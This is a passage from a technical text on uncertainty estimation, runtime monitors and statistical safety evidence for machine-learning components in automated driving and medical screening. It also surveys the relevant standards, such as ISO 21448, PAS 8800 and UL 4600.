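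A fallback can also replace the network's output with a more cautious value. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) simulated one vehicle following another closely. A network estimates how well the leader's tyres grip the road. If the estimate is too low, the follower underestimates how hard the leader can brake and drives too close.

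One design switches to the worst-case grip when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Another uses the whole distribution of possible values and picks a grip high enough that the true value is very unlikely to exceed it. In both designs, the accepted uncertainty can be fixed or can depend on the situation. In the simulation, it was 1 in 100,000 when a driver was supervising and 1 in a million otherwise. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the average distances the follower had to keep were:

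| Accepted uncertainty | Switch to the worst case | Choose a cautious value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12.6 m | 10.6 m |
| Depends on the situation | 12.3 m | 10.4 m |

Always assuming the worst case required 14.7 metres. However, the simulated monitor used the same probability distribution that generated the true grip. The shorter distances therefore show the benefit of a correct estimate, but they do not show that any method can produce one.

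The cautious value can still be unsafe if the estimate is biased. Suppose the child is 20 metres away, but the networks estimate 28.6 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.4 metres including noise. The engineer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that the person is nearer than the chosen value. If the errors are assumed to be Gaussian, the system subtracts about 4.3 metres from the estimate and plans for a person 24.3 metres away.

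### Counting missed failures by cause

A monitor that triggers a fallback when the networks disagree can catch most failures caused by sparse training data, but almost none caused by a bias the networks share. Suppose the pedestrian component fails on 1,000 of every million frames. The training data were sparse for 600 of these, and the networks tend to disagree on them. In the other 400, the networks share a bias and tend to agree.

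| Cause | Failures | Share caught | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse data | 600 | 90% | 540 | 60 |
| Model bias | 400 | 10% | 40 | 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | 58% | 580 | 420 |

An engineer who tested the monitor only on failures from sparse data would measure a 90 per cent catch rate and expect it to miss 100 failures per million frames. It actually misses 420, and bias causes 360 of those failures.

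The breakdown also shows where more work would help. Raising the catch rate for sparse-data failures from 90 to 99 per cent would still leave 366 missed failures, whereas halving the network's bias failures through retraining would leave 240, with no change to the monitor.

The engineer cannot be certain of the cause of every failure, but retraining the network on new datasets and with new seeds gives an indication. A failure that recurs in nearly every retrained network is mostly due to bias, while one that appears in only some of them is mostly due to variance.

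### The trade between errors and coverage

A stricter threshold catches more failures but also rejects more frames that the network got right. To see the trade, the engineer sorts the test frames by their uncertainty estimate $u$ and calculates two quantities for each threshold $t$:

$$\text{coverage}(t)=P(u\le t),\qquad \text{risk}(t)=P(\text{failure}\mid u\le t)$$

Coverage is the share of frames the monitor accepts, and risk is the failure rate among them. Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk–coverage curve*. At full coverage, the risk is the network's ordinary failure rate, here 1,000 per million frames. If the estimate is unrelated to failures, the curve is flat.

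Suppose the monitor in the example also raises an alarm on 5 per cent of the frames the network got right. It then raises 49,950 false alarms and 580 correct ones, so about one alarm in 87 coincides with a failure. The monitor accepts the other 949,470 frames, of which 420 are failures. The coverage is 95 per cent and the risk is 442 failures per million accepted frames.

Tightening the threshold further may do little to reduce the risk. If the threshold already rejects every sparse-data failure but rejects bias failures no more often than ordinary frames, the risk stays at 400 failures per million accepted frames, whether the car accepts 80 per cent of frames or 20 per cent.

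The risk can even rise. If all 400 bias failures have very low estimates, as with the child, a monitor that accepts only the most certain half of the frames still accepts all 400, and the risk is then 800 per million accepted frames. An engineer who sees the curve rise as coverage falls has found a group of confident errors, and should inspect those frames before choosing a threshold.

### Why the failure rates cannot be multiplied

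It is tempting to multiply the network's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{failure, no alarm})=P(\text{failure})\times P(\text{no alarm}\mid\text{failure})$$

The last factor is the miss rate on the network's own failures. In the example it is 42 per cent, so $0.001\times0.42$ gives the 420 missed failures per million frames. Using the miss rate from another set of failures, such as the 10 per cent for sparse data, gives the wrong answer.

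An ensemble-based monitor usually shares its training images, labels and camera with the network it monitors, so both have the same blind spots. A separate sensor helps, but bad conditions can still affect both sensors at once. Suppose a lidar can also trigger the brakes:

| Conditions | Share of frames | Camera fails | Lidar fails | Both fail, per million frames overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
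| Heavy rain | 5% | 2% | 10% | 100 |

The camera fails on 0.1095 per cent of all frames and the lidar on 0.595 per cent. Multiplying these rates predicts about 6.5 joint failures per million frames. The true number is about 100, or 15 times as many. The two sensors fail independently within each condition, so the dependence comes only from rain.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) shows how large this effect can be. In the study, a network classified each traffic sign in ten successive frames, and the results were combined by majority vote. The network was wrong on 7.89 per cent of single frames. If those errors were independent, the vote after ten frames would be wrong for less than 0.1 per cent of signs. It was wrong for 3.69 per cent, because dirt on the lens or poor light can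 affect all ten frames. The study measured repeated errors by one network, but lasting conditions can also cause a model and its monitor to fail together.

The engineer should count how often the monitor and the network fail together before claiming that the monitor is diverse, meaning that it tends to fail in different situations from the network. This requires recordings that neither development team has used and that contain enough of the network's failures in each condition. In the lidar example, the engineer would find that the lidar misses 9 per cent of the pedestrians the camera misses, compared with 0.6 per cent overall.

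Using different sensors, training recordings, labellers and developers is a good reason to expect diversity, but only the joint count measures it. The engineer should also test faults that could disable both parts, such as a loose mounting, a power dip or a clock error.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An *uncertainty wrapper* estimates a network's error rate without using the network's internal calculations. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the method. The engineer lists conditions that affect the images, such as rain, darkness, motion blur and dirt on the lens. A decision tree uses these conditions to divide the images into groups, so that images in the same group have a similar risk of error. The engineer then measures each group's error rate on separate calibration images and calculates an upper confidence limit for it. During operation, the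 wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and outputs that group's limit. It can also check whether the car has left its intended area of use, for example from its GPS position.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, call an uncertainty estimate dependable only if it is a justified upper limit at a stated confidence level. They also cite a comparison in which wrappers had advantages over deep ensembles in difficult settings, such as limited training data.

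In the traffic-sign study, Groß and colleagues used a confidence level of 99.9 per cent and at least 200 calibration images per group. They also gave the wrapper information from earlier frames, such as how many agreed with the majority vote. In 65.9 per cent of cases, the wrapper could put an upper limit of 0.72 per cent on the probability of error.

Like a conformal interval, a wrapper's limit includes error from bias but holds only on average over a group. If the tree doesn't separate children from adults, a child in clear daylight gets the same low estimate as an adult in those conditions.

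The stated confidence may also be too high because many of the calibration images are not independent. They came from only 392 series of real images, which Groß and colleagues copied 28 times with different simulated weather and lighting. The figure of 0.72 per cent is also 720 times the 1 in 100,000 accepted in the vehicle-following simulation with a supervising driver. The two tasks differ, but the gap suggests that a wrapper on its own would rarely meet such a strict threshold.

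### Monitoring an agent with an ensemble

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) trained an ensemble of agents to cross a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, then added an unfamiliar kind of obstacle. Their monitor counts how many agents choose each move and raises an alarm when the choices are widely spread.

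Using the agents' disagreement to trigger a fallback causes false alarms when two moves are equally good. If the goal lies diagonally ahead, some agents go up and others go sideways, though neither move is dangerous. Eilers and colleagues therefore replace the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar one, measure the disagreement again and subtract it from the first measurement.

| Monitor | Missed hazards per 1,000 | False alarms |
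|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | None |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3.9 | 11.5% |
| Disagreement after subtraction | 2.5 | 11.2% |

The example safety claim sets a limit of 3 missed hazards per 1,000, and only the version with subtraction meets it. However, the subtraction requires knowing which obstacle is unfamiliar, and that is much of what a monitor on a real street has to detect. The test also assumes that every alarm leads the agent around the obstacle, so it does not cover the fallback. The thresholds were apparently tuned on the same grid positions that produced the reported rates.

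### Adjusting the estimate to operating conditions

The same uncertainty estimate can correspond to different error rates in different weather. Suppose that when the network's estimated uncertainty is low, its detections are right 99 per cent of the time in dry weather but only 90 per cent in rain. A monitor that detects rain can then slow the car even though the estimate has not changed.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies this adjustment to automated valet parking, where a car parks itself after the driver gets out. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditions and outcomes with a table of probabilities for each link. A hazard analysis determines which conditions matter, such as rain, fog, light and speed. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine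 them. The diagram also includes the neural network's uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout and the quality of the training and test data. During operation, the car enters the current conditions and calculates an updated confidence.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in the CARLA driving simulator but did not report missed failures or false alarms, so there is no evidence yet that the adjusted number predicts errors better than dropout alone. Some of the limits they learned from simulation data also look wrong. At high speed in heavy rain, one pair of rules puts the car inside its operational design domain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and outside it when visibility is better. An engineer should check such rules by hand before a monitor uses them.

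### Referring uncertain cases to clinicians

In medicine, the fallback is often a person. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study of 41,469 breast-screening exams from 2003 to 2018. Two radiologists normally read each exam. The proposed scheme uses an AI model's decision alone when the model's uncertainty is low, and sends the other exams to the two radiologists.

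The researchers set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The entropy of the model's average score for the most suspicious region, a measure of total uncertainty, worked best as the signal. The model's predictions counted as certain for 38 per cent of exams. The scheme would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 under standard reading, and the share of women recalled for further tests would have hardly changed.

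Some confident errors remained. Among the exams where the model was certain, it detected 85.4 per cent of cancers and the radiologists detected 88.9 per cent. At about 10 cancers per 1,000 of these exams, that means roughly 11 confident misses out of 77 cancers, compared with about 9 misses by the radiologists. RSNA describes only one cancer that radiologists found at screening and the model would have missed with a certain score. One of the two radiologists had also judged that exam normal. (A single extra miss does not quite fit the difference in detection rates, which implies two or three.)

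The study used old exams, so no radiologist knew that the model had been uncertain. That knowledge can change decisions, as *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 259 clinicians. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI model scored each of three causes. For some clinicians, the model withheld the scores likely to mislead them and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

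| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians had the wrong scores. The difference between 55 and 62 per cent accuracy was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had to tick a box confirming that the message was not an opinion.

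Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so the system withheld every wrong score and only a few correct ones. It was far better than any real monitor, but the clinicians still missed more treatments. An engineer therefore has to count failures after the fallback as well as before it. In the pedestrian example, if drivers mishandle 10 per cent of the 580 failures that the monitor catches, those 58 failures raise the total from 420 to 478 per million frames.

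Experience with similar tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so it does not show that training would prevent the problem.

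## Turning test and field records into a failure-rate claim

The monitoring example assumed that the pedestrian component fails on 1,000 of every million frames. In a real project, the engineer has to estimate that number from tests and recorded driving, because uncertainty estimates for single images do not provide it. Predicted probabilities give a correct failure rate only if they are calibrated for the streets in question, which the engineer can check only by counting mistakes.

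### The condition for an acceptably safe component

Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, write the safety requirement as a contract. Whenever an input $i$ meets the assumptions $A$ about the operating conditions, the model's output $M(i)$ should meet the guarantees $G$, such as locating a pedestrian to within half a metre. No realistic model always does this, so they call a model acceptably safe if it does so often enough:

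$$P\big(G(i,M(i))\mid A(i)\big)\ge AC$$

$AC$ is the acceptance criterion, for example 0.9999. The actual failure rate is 1 minus this probability. The measured rate can differ because a test usually weights every input equally, however common it is on the road. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the two rates the "assurance gap".

Suppose the component fails on 0.1 per cent of clear images and 2 per cent of foggy ones. If 5 per cent of the test images are foggy, the measured failure rate is 0.195 per cent. If 20 per cent of real driving is in fog, the actual rate is 0.48 per cent. Adding more test images in the same mix would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

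The gap can also come from what the test measures. Engineers often cannot directly observe whether the guarantees hold, so they measure properties they believe are related. For example, a test might count how many pedestrians the component detects, when safety depends on detecting them early enough to brake. More test images will not close this part of the gap, so engineers have to argue separately that they are measuring the right property.

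### What a test without failures shows

Even a test with the right mix and the right measurement is finite. If the component fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, it passes them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a component completes 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000, because a component with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the rate is that low, which would also depend on what the engineers knew before the test. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. Restoring the original bound would take about 4,740 trials in total, with no second failure.

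If only 30 of the 3,000 trials were in fog, the bound on the failure rate in fog is about 1 in 10. This is compatible with the overall bound because fog made up only 1 per cent of the test. In a region where fog makes up 20 per cent of driving, the test would not rule out an overall failure rate of almost 2 per cent from failures in fog alone.

The formula also assumes independent trials. At ten frames a second, 3,000 frames are five minutes of video. If the video shows 30 pedestrians for ten seconds each, and the component detects each pedestrian in either all of the frames or none, the engineer has 30 independent trials and a bound of about 1 in 10.

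For a monitor that either allows the car's planned action or intervenes, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) counts each decision as one trial, not each sensor reading. Successive decisions can still depend on one another, so the paper treats independence as an approximation at best. It can also be hard to tell whether an intervention was correct. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have been unnecessary, so the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The paper's statistical analysis assumes this reconstruction is correct.

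### The limit on what testing can demonstrate

A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how much testing it would take to believe such a number. They assume a constant failure rate of $\lambda$ per hour and treat every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible before the test. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

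$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t=t_0$, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, the odds of another thousand are therefore even. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take about 114,000 years with one copy of the system or 114 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

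Starting with a more favourable belief is of limited help. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants to conclude, after a 1,000-hour test, that the software has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a million hours. With the two starting beliefs they work through, the observer must already have put that chance at 46 or 50 per cent before the test, so the test adds almost nothing to the conclusion.

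They attribute the limit to a shortage of evidence, which better statistics cannot fix. One alternative is to design the surrounding system so that it does not need such reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Prior knowledge is more useful when the target is less extreme, but ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. An assessor can rarely justify that much detail, and when the data contain few or no failures, those details can determine the result. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a few statements that the assessor can defend, and gives the result for the least favourable prior compatible with them.

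Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. The assessor has a prior confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a less strict bound $p$. After $n$ miles without a failure, the lowest confidence that any compatible prior can give is

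$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Under the least favourable prior, all the good cars have a failure rate exactly at the goal, the rate at which a good car is most likely to have had a failure. The bad cars all have rates just above $p$, which gives them the best chance of having had none.

The claim in their example is that the car is as safe as American drivers were in 2013, at 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The engineering goal is a hundred times safer. For 95 per cent confidence, the car needs this many miles without a fatality:

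| Method | Miles |
|---|---|
| Classical bound | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

The reduction of 206 million miles depends entirely on the 90 per cent prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that avoid machine learning, since engineers can verify these by conventional means. An assessor without grounds for that confidence cannot use the lower mileage. The prior knowledge also cannot support a claim of a failure rate below the engineering goal, however far the car drives.

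They also calculate how many more miles the car needs if it moves to a second city after 69 million fatality-free miles in the first. It needs none if the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, another 19 million there if the assessor is 99 per cent confident of that, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80 per cent confident. A manufacturer that wants to reuse its records therefore needs very good evidence that the two places are alike.

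"Conservative" describes only the choice of prior, so the result can still be too optimistic if the statistical model is wrong or the log omits something important. Salako and Muhammad show this for logs that record a failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed hazard. In one scenario, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. To regain 95 per cent confidence, an assessor who knows only that it failed needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while one who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion.

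The difference arises because, in the least favourable case, good monitors almost never make that particular kind of mistake, so a single one is strong evidence against the monitor. If the assessor cannot assume a minimum rate for each type of failure, the lowest justifiable confidence drops to zero and stays there. If the log does not record the failure types, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible split between false alarms and missed hazards and use the lowest confidence.

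### Why a spotless record can lower confidence

The formulas so far assume independent trials. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) add a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another, and let the assessor state some doubt about independence. Under the least favourable prior, confidence rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls towards zero.

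A simplified example shows why. Suppose the claim is that the component fails on less than 1 in 10,000 trials, and the assessor considers three possibilities:

| Possibility | Prior probability | Chance of $n$ passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on 1 in 100,000, independently | 75% | about $e^{-n/100{,}000}$ |
| Fails on 1 in 10,000, independently | 24% | about $e^{-n/10{,}000}$ |
| Fails on 1 in 10,000, but all trials in a test pass or fail together | 1% | 99.99% |

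Only the 1-in-100,000 component satisfies the claim. After 50,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the component is this one rises from 75 to 97.5 per cent by Bayes' rule, but after 500,000 it falls to 34 per cent. Even this component would be expected to fail about five times in 500,000 tests, so a record with no failures suggests that the test is faulty. The test cases may be too easy, or the software that checks the results may be missing failures.

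Salako and Zhao find that confidence does not collapse in this way if the software may be free of faults, as a simple reactor shutdown system might be. Nobody can expect a neural network that detects pedestrians to be free of faults. They also find that a few failures can leave the assessor more confident than none, because failures followed by successes are evidence against the all-or-nothing possibility. A suspiciously long clean record is therefore a reason to examine the test, for example by inserting scenes that the component is known to get wrong and checking that the test records the failures.

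### Counting evidence by situation

A single failure rate hides differences between conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rainy, night", and keep separate counts of successes $r$ and failures $s$ for each. They express the counts in *subjective logic*, a calculus in which an opinion about a claim consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1:

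$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

$W$ sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty, and is 2 in the experiments. The estimated probability of success is $b+au$, where $a$ is the probability assumed without evidence, usually 0.5. With no evidence, $u$ is 1 and the estimate is $a$. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a standard Bayesian distribution over an unknown probability.

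The calculus also has rules for combining opinions. One rule multiplies opinions about the weather and the time of day to give an opinion about the situation. Another combines the opinions for each situation, weighted by how often it occurs, into an overall opinion for the component. Herd and colleagues chose this approach so that engineers can keep a separate record for each learned component without a statistical model of the whole car.

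In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates approached the known failure rates. The simulation satisfied all the assumptions of the method, so this is mainly a check that the software works. The more informative test used an object detector on 10,000 validation images from the BDD100K driving dataset, in which people had marked every visible person. The measure is recall, the share of marked people that the detector found:

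| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk are less than 0.1 per cent of the total, so they barely affect the pooled recall. If the detector's true recall in these conditions were 0.65 and the 22 cases were independent, the chance of it finding five or fewer people would be below 1 in 10,000. Herd and colleagues treat this situation as one that looks adequate but needs more testing before deployment, which understates the evidence against the detector. More testing would narrow the estimate, but the engineer already has reason to exclude these conditions or retrain the detector.

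These recalls are not safety failure rates, because a distant, half-hidden person and someone directly in front of the car count equally in them. Calculating a safety failure rate would require counting only the misses that matter for braking.

Herd and colleagues also combined the situations into one overall opinion. The estimated recall was again 0.653, but the uncertainty $u$ was 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled value of 0.000081. The combined figure retains the uncertainty about rare situations and about how often each one occurs. An uncertainty of 0.00174 corresponds to about 1,150 cases instead of 24,650. The standard deviation of the recall rises by a smaller factor, 4.6, from 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points, because $u$ is inversely proportional to the number of cases, while the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

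The two recalls agree because the frequencies of the situations came from the same images as the counts. If fog at dawn is more common where the car will drive, the engineer has to enter the new frequencies, and the overall recall will fall.

### When the situation is uncertain

When the car's situation is uncertain during operation, Herd and colleagues divide each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the probability of fog is 0.8 and the probability of clear weather is 0.2, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of a failure in clear weather. Neither of their experiments tested this rule, because every observation belonged to a known situation.

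They did test what happens when evidence ends up in the wrong place, by moving up to half of the clear-day cases into other situations. The estimated recall in fog at dawn or dusk rose quickly, because 22 genuine cases carry little weight. They report that the uncertainty increased as well, and conclude that such mistakes do not lead to overconfidence. That conflicts with their own formula, in which adding cases to a situation always lowers $u$. Moving just 1 per cent of the clear-day cases, about 28 people found and 15 missed, has this effect on fog at dawn or dusk:

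| | Cases | Estimated recall | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct assignment | 22 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| With 1% of clear-day cases added | 64 | 0.51 | 0.030 |

The estimated recall doubles and the stated uncertainty falls by almost two thirds, although nobody has observed another person in fog.

The rule for dividing observations can cause the same error even if every image is labelled correctly. If a weather classifier gives every clear-day image a 1 per cent probability of fog at dawn, the rule adds the same 42 cases to the foggy count. A full Bayesian update would do better because it would account for the fact that a miss is more likely than a successful detection to have happened in fog. A simpler precaution is to count a case towards a rare situation only when the evidence for that situation is strong, and to have someone check those images by hand.

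### Checking the situations and the trials

The value of $u$ depends only on the number of cases and on $W$. Like the disagreement in an ensemble, it covers only the uncertainty represented in its statistical model, and it shrinks as data accumulate even if the model is wrong. Suppose 42 of the 4,242 people in the clear-day images were children, and the detector missed every one. The estimated recall would still be 0.650 and $u$ would still be 0.0005. Ten times as many images with the same mix would reduce $u$ to 0.00005 without revealing the failure to detect children.

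Dependence between trials has a similar effect. If the camera had filmed each of the 22 people in fog for ten frames, and the engineer had counted every frame as a separate trial, $u$ would have fallen from 0.083 to 0.009 with hardly any new information. The method also gives old records the same weight as new ones, so a long history with an earlier version of the software can hide a fault in the current one.

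Defining situations more finely reduces the mixing but leaves less evidence for each one. Ten conditions with three possible values each give 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the BDD100K test. Most situations would have few cases or none, and their estimates would mostly reflect the assumed value $a$. Herd and colleagues suggest arranging situations in a hierarchy so that related ones can share evidence, but this is only safe where the component behaves similarly across them.

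The engineer can test for both problems by comparing separate drives within one situation. Suppose 100 drives each contain 30 pedestrians, and the overall recall is 90 per cent. If the trials were independent with the same probability of success, the recall of individual drives would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{30}}=5.5\text{ percentage points}$$

If the observed standard deviation is 15 points, the variance is 7.5 times as large as expected. The 3,000 pedestrians then give an estimate of overall recall only about as precise as 400 independent trials would, so the engineer should use 400 when calculating $u$ or a confidence bound. The worst drives may also share a condition, such as a low sun or a nearby school, that should be treated as a separate situation. Comparing the drives cannot reveal a type of situation that none of them included.

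## What safety standards and regulators ask for

Safety standards and regulators mostly require evidence of how often a system fails and under what conditions. This evidence concerns the system's total error. Engineers usually choose for themselves whether to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, and if they do, they have to justify the estimate like any other safety measure.

A law binds a manufacturer directly, while a standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. Within an international standard, "shall" marks a requirement, and an annex labelled "informative" contains only guidance.

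### Cars

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides the safety of car electronics between two main standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function is not good enough for the situation.

ISO 21448 calls such a weakness a *functional insufficiency* and the circumstance that exposes it a *triggering condition*. In the pedestrian example, the network's reliance on adult height is the insufficiency, and a child in the road is the triggering condition. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineer knows about them. Engineers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020) describes this search as the purpose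 of the standard's earlier version. Ensemble disagreement can guide the search, but an engineer who inspects only the images on which the networks disagree will miss the child, because the networks agree on that image.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, requires less expert agreement than a full international standard. The introduction to PAS 8800 states that AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so the document focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

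PAS 8800 includes a section on refining safety requirements "to manage uncertainty". The ISO draft of August 2024 lists "confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification" in an informative annex, next to measures such as data augmentation. Neither heading separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The specification's scope excludes the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks, so engineers have to look elsewhere for advice on how many networks an ensemble needs or how to check the spread of its predictions.

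PAS 8800 requires evidence that safety measures work. According to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), an argument must support the effectiveness of the chosen combination of measures. If an ensemble's disagreement triggers the brakes, it is one of those measures, and the engineer needs evidence that the disagreement rises when the network fails. The guidance also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so a learned monitor can have its own safety requirements.

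PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in limited conditions and can ask the driver to take over. Without such a target, even a perfect estimate of the component's error would not show whether the component is good enough.

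ISO PAS 8800 is due for replacement. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two earlier projects to revise it. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for every AI technology, leaving refinements for particular methods, such as machine learning, to later parts. Any specific rule on uncertainty estimates is therefore more likely to appear in those later parts. Work on a separate report on applying PAS 8800 to automotive examples began in June 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

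UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but does not set a numerical pass mark or prescribe one method. The United Nations rules for driverless systems adopted in June 2026 also centre on a safety case. A manufacturer can offer an uncertainty estimate as evidence in such a case, but has to argue what the estimate proves.

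### A worked example with a stop-sign detector

Hawkins wrote his example of PAS 8800 for BSI, the British standards body. It concerns a camera component that finds stop signs, and its requirements are unusually concrete:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Missed signs | Detect the sign correctly in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres |
| False detections | Where there is no sign, "not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" |
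| Position | Place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Performance of the network | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Robustness | Keep that precision across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscured signs and damaged signs |

The first requirement is based on the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles that the vehicle's safety analysis permits. The engineer combines this number with how many signs the car will pass, how many frames it needs to recognise each one, and its braking distance.

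None of the requirements includes an uncertainty estimate, and a component can meet the 95 per cent limit while missing some signs entirely. Suppose the car passes 1,000 stop signs, and each appears in the same number of frames. A component that misses one frame in 20 for every sign meets the limit, and the car can still detect each sign in the many other frames. A component that misses every frame of 50 signs and none of the others also meets the limit, but the car drives past those 50 signs. The engineer therefore needs to count failures per sign as well as per frame.

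The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. It may mean that false detections must occur in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, which at ten frames a second still allows about one every ten seconds on average. Or it may mean that the network must never assign a probability above 99 per cent to a sign that does not exist. On the second reading, safety depends on the network's confidence estimates, so the engineer has to show that they are valid.

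Mean average precision cannot show that, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. To calculate it, the engineer sorts the detections of one class from most to least confident. Moving down the list, the engineer records what share of the detections so far are real and what share of the real signs they include, then summarises the results in one number. Mean average precision is the average of this number over all classes. If a developer halves every confidence, it stays the same, although a calibration test would detect the change. No detection can then exceed 50 per cent confidence, so the component automatically meets the second reading of the requirement.

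According to Hawkins, the engineer has to justify the 0.90 threshold. The score it applies to combines misses, false detections and position errors, and it measures position by the overlap of two boxes in the image, not in metres. The engineer therefore has to show that any position error above 1.2 metres on the road also counts as an error in the image.

The data requirements show where epistemic uncertainty is likely to be high. Of the six conditions in the robustness requirement, three have four levels and three have three, giving $4^3\times3^3=1{,}728$ combinations. With 43 classes of sign, there are 74,304 combinations of sign and conditions, but the dataset has about 52,000 images. Some combinations are impossible and the developers merge some classes, but many of the remaining combinations will have few real images or none.

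Developers in the example fill gaps with synthetic fog, glare and rain. Low disagreement on such images does not show that the network has learned to handle real weather. The best detector that Keser and colleagues tested missed far more images with real rain than with synthetic rain.

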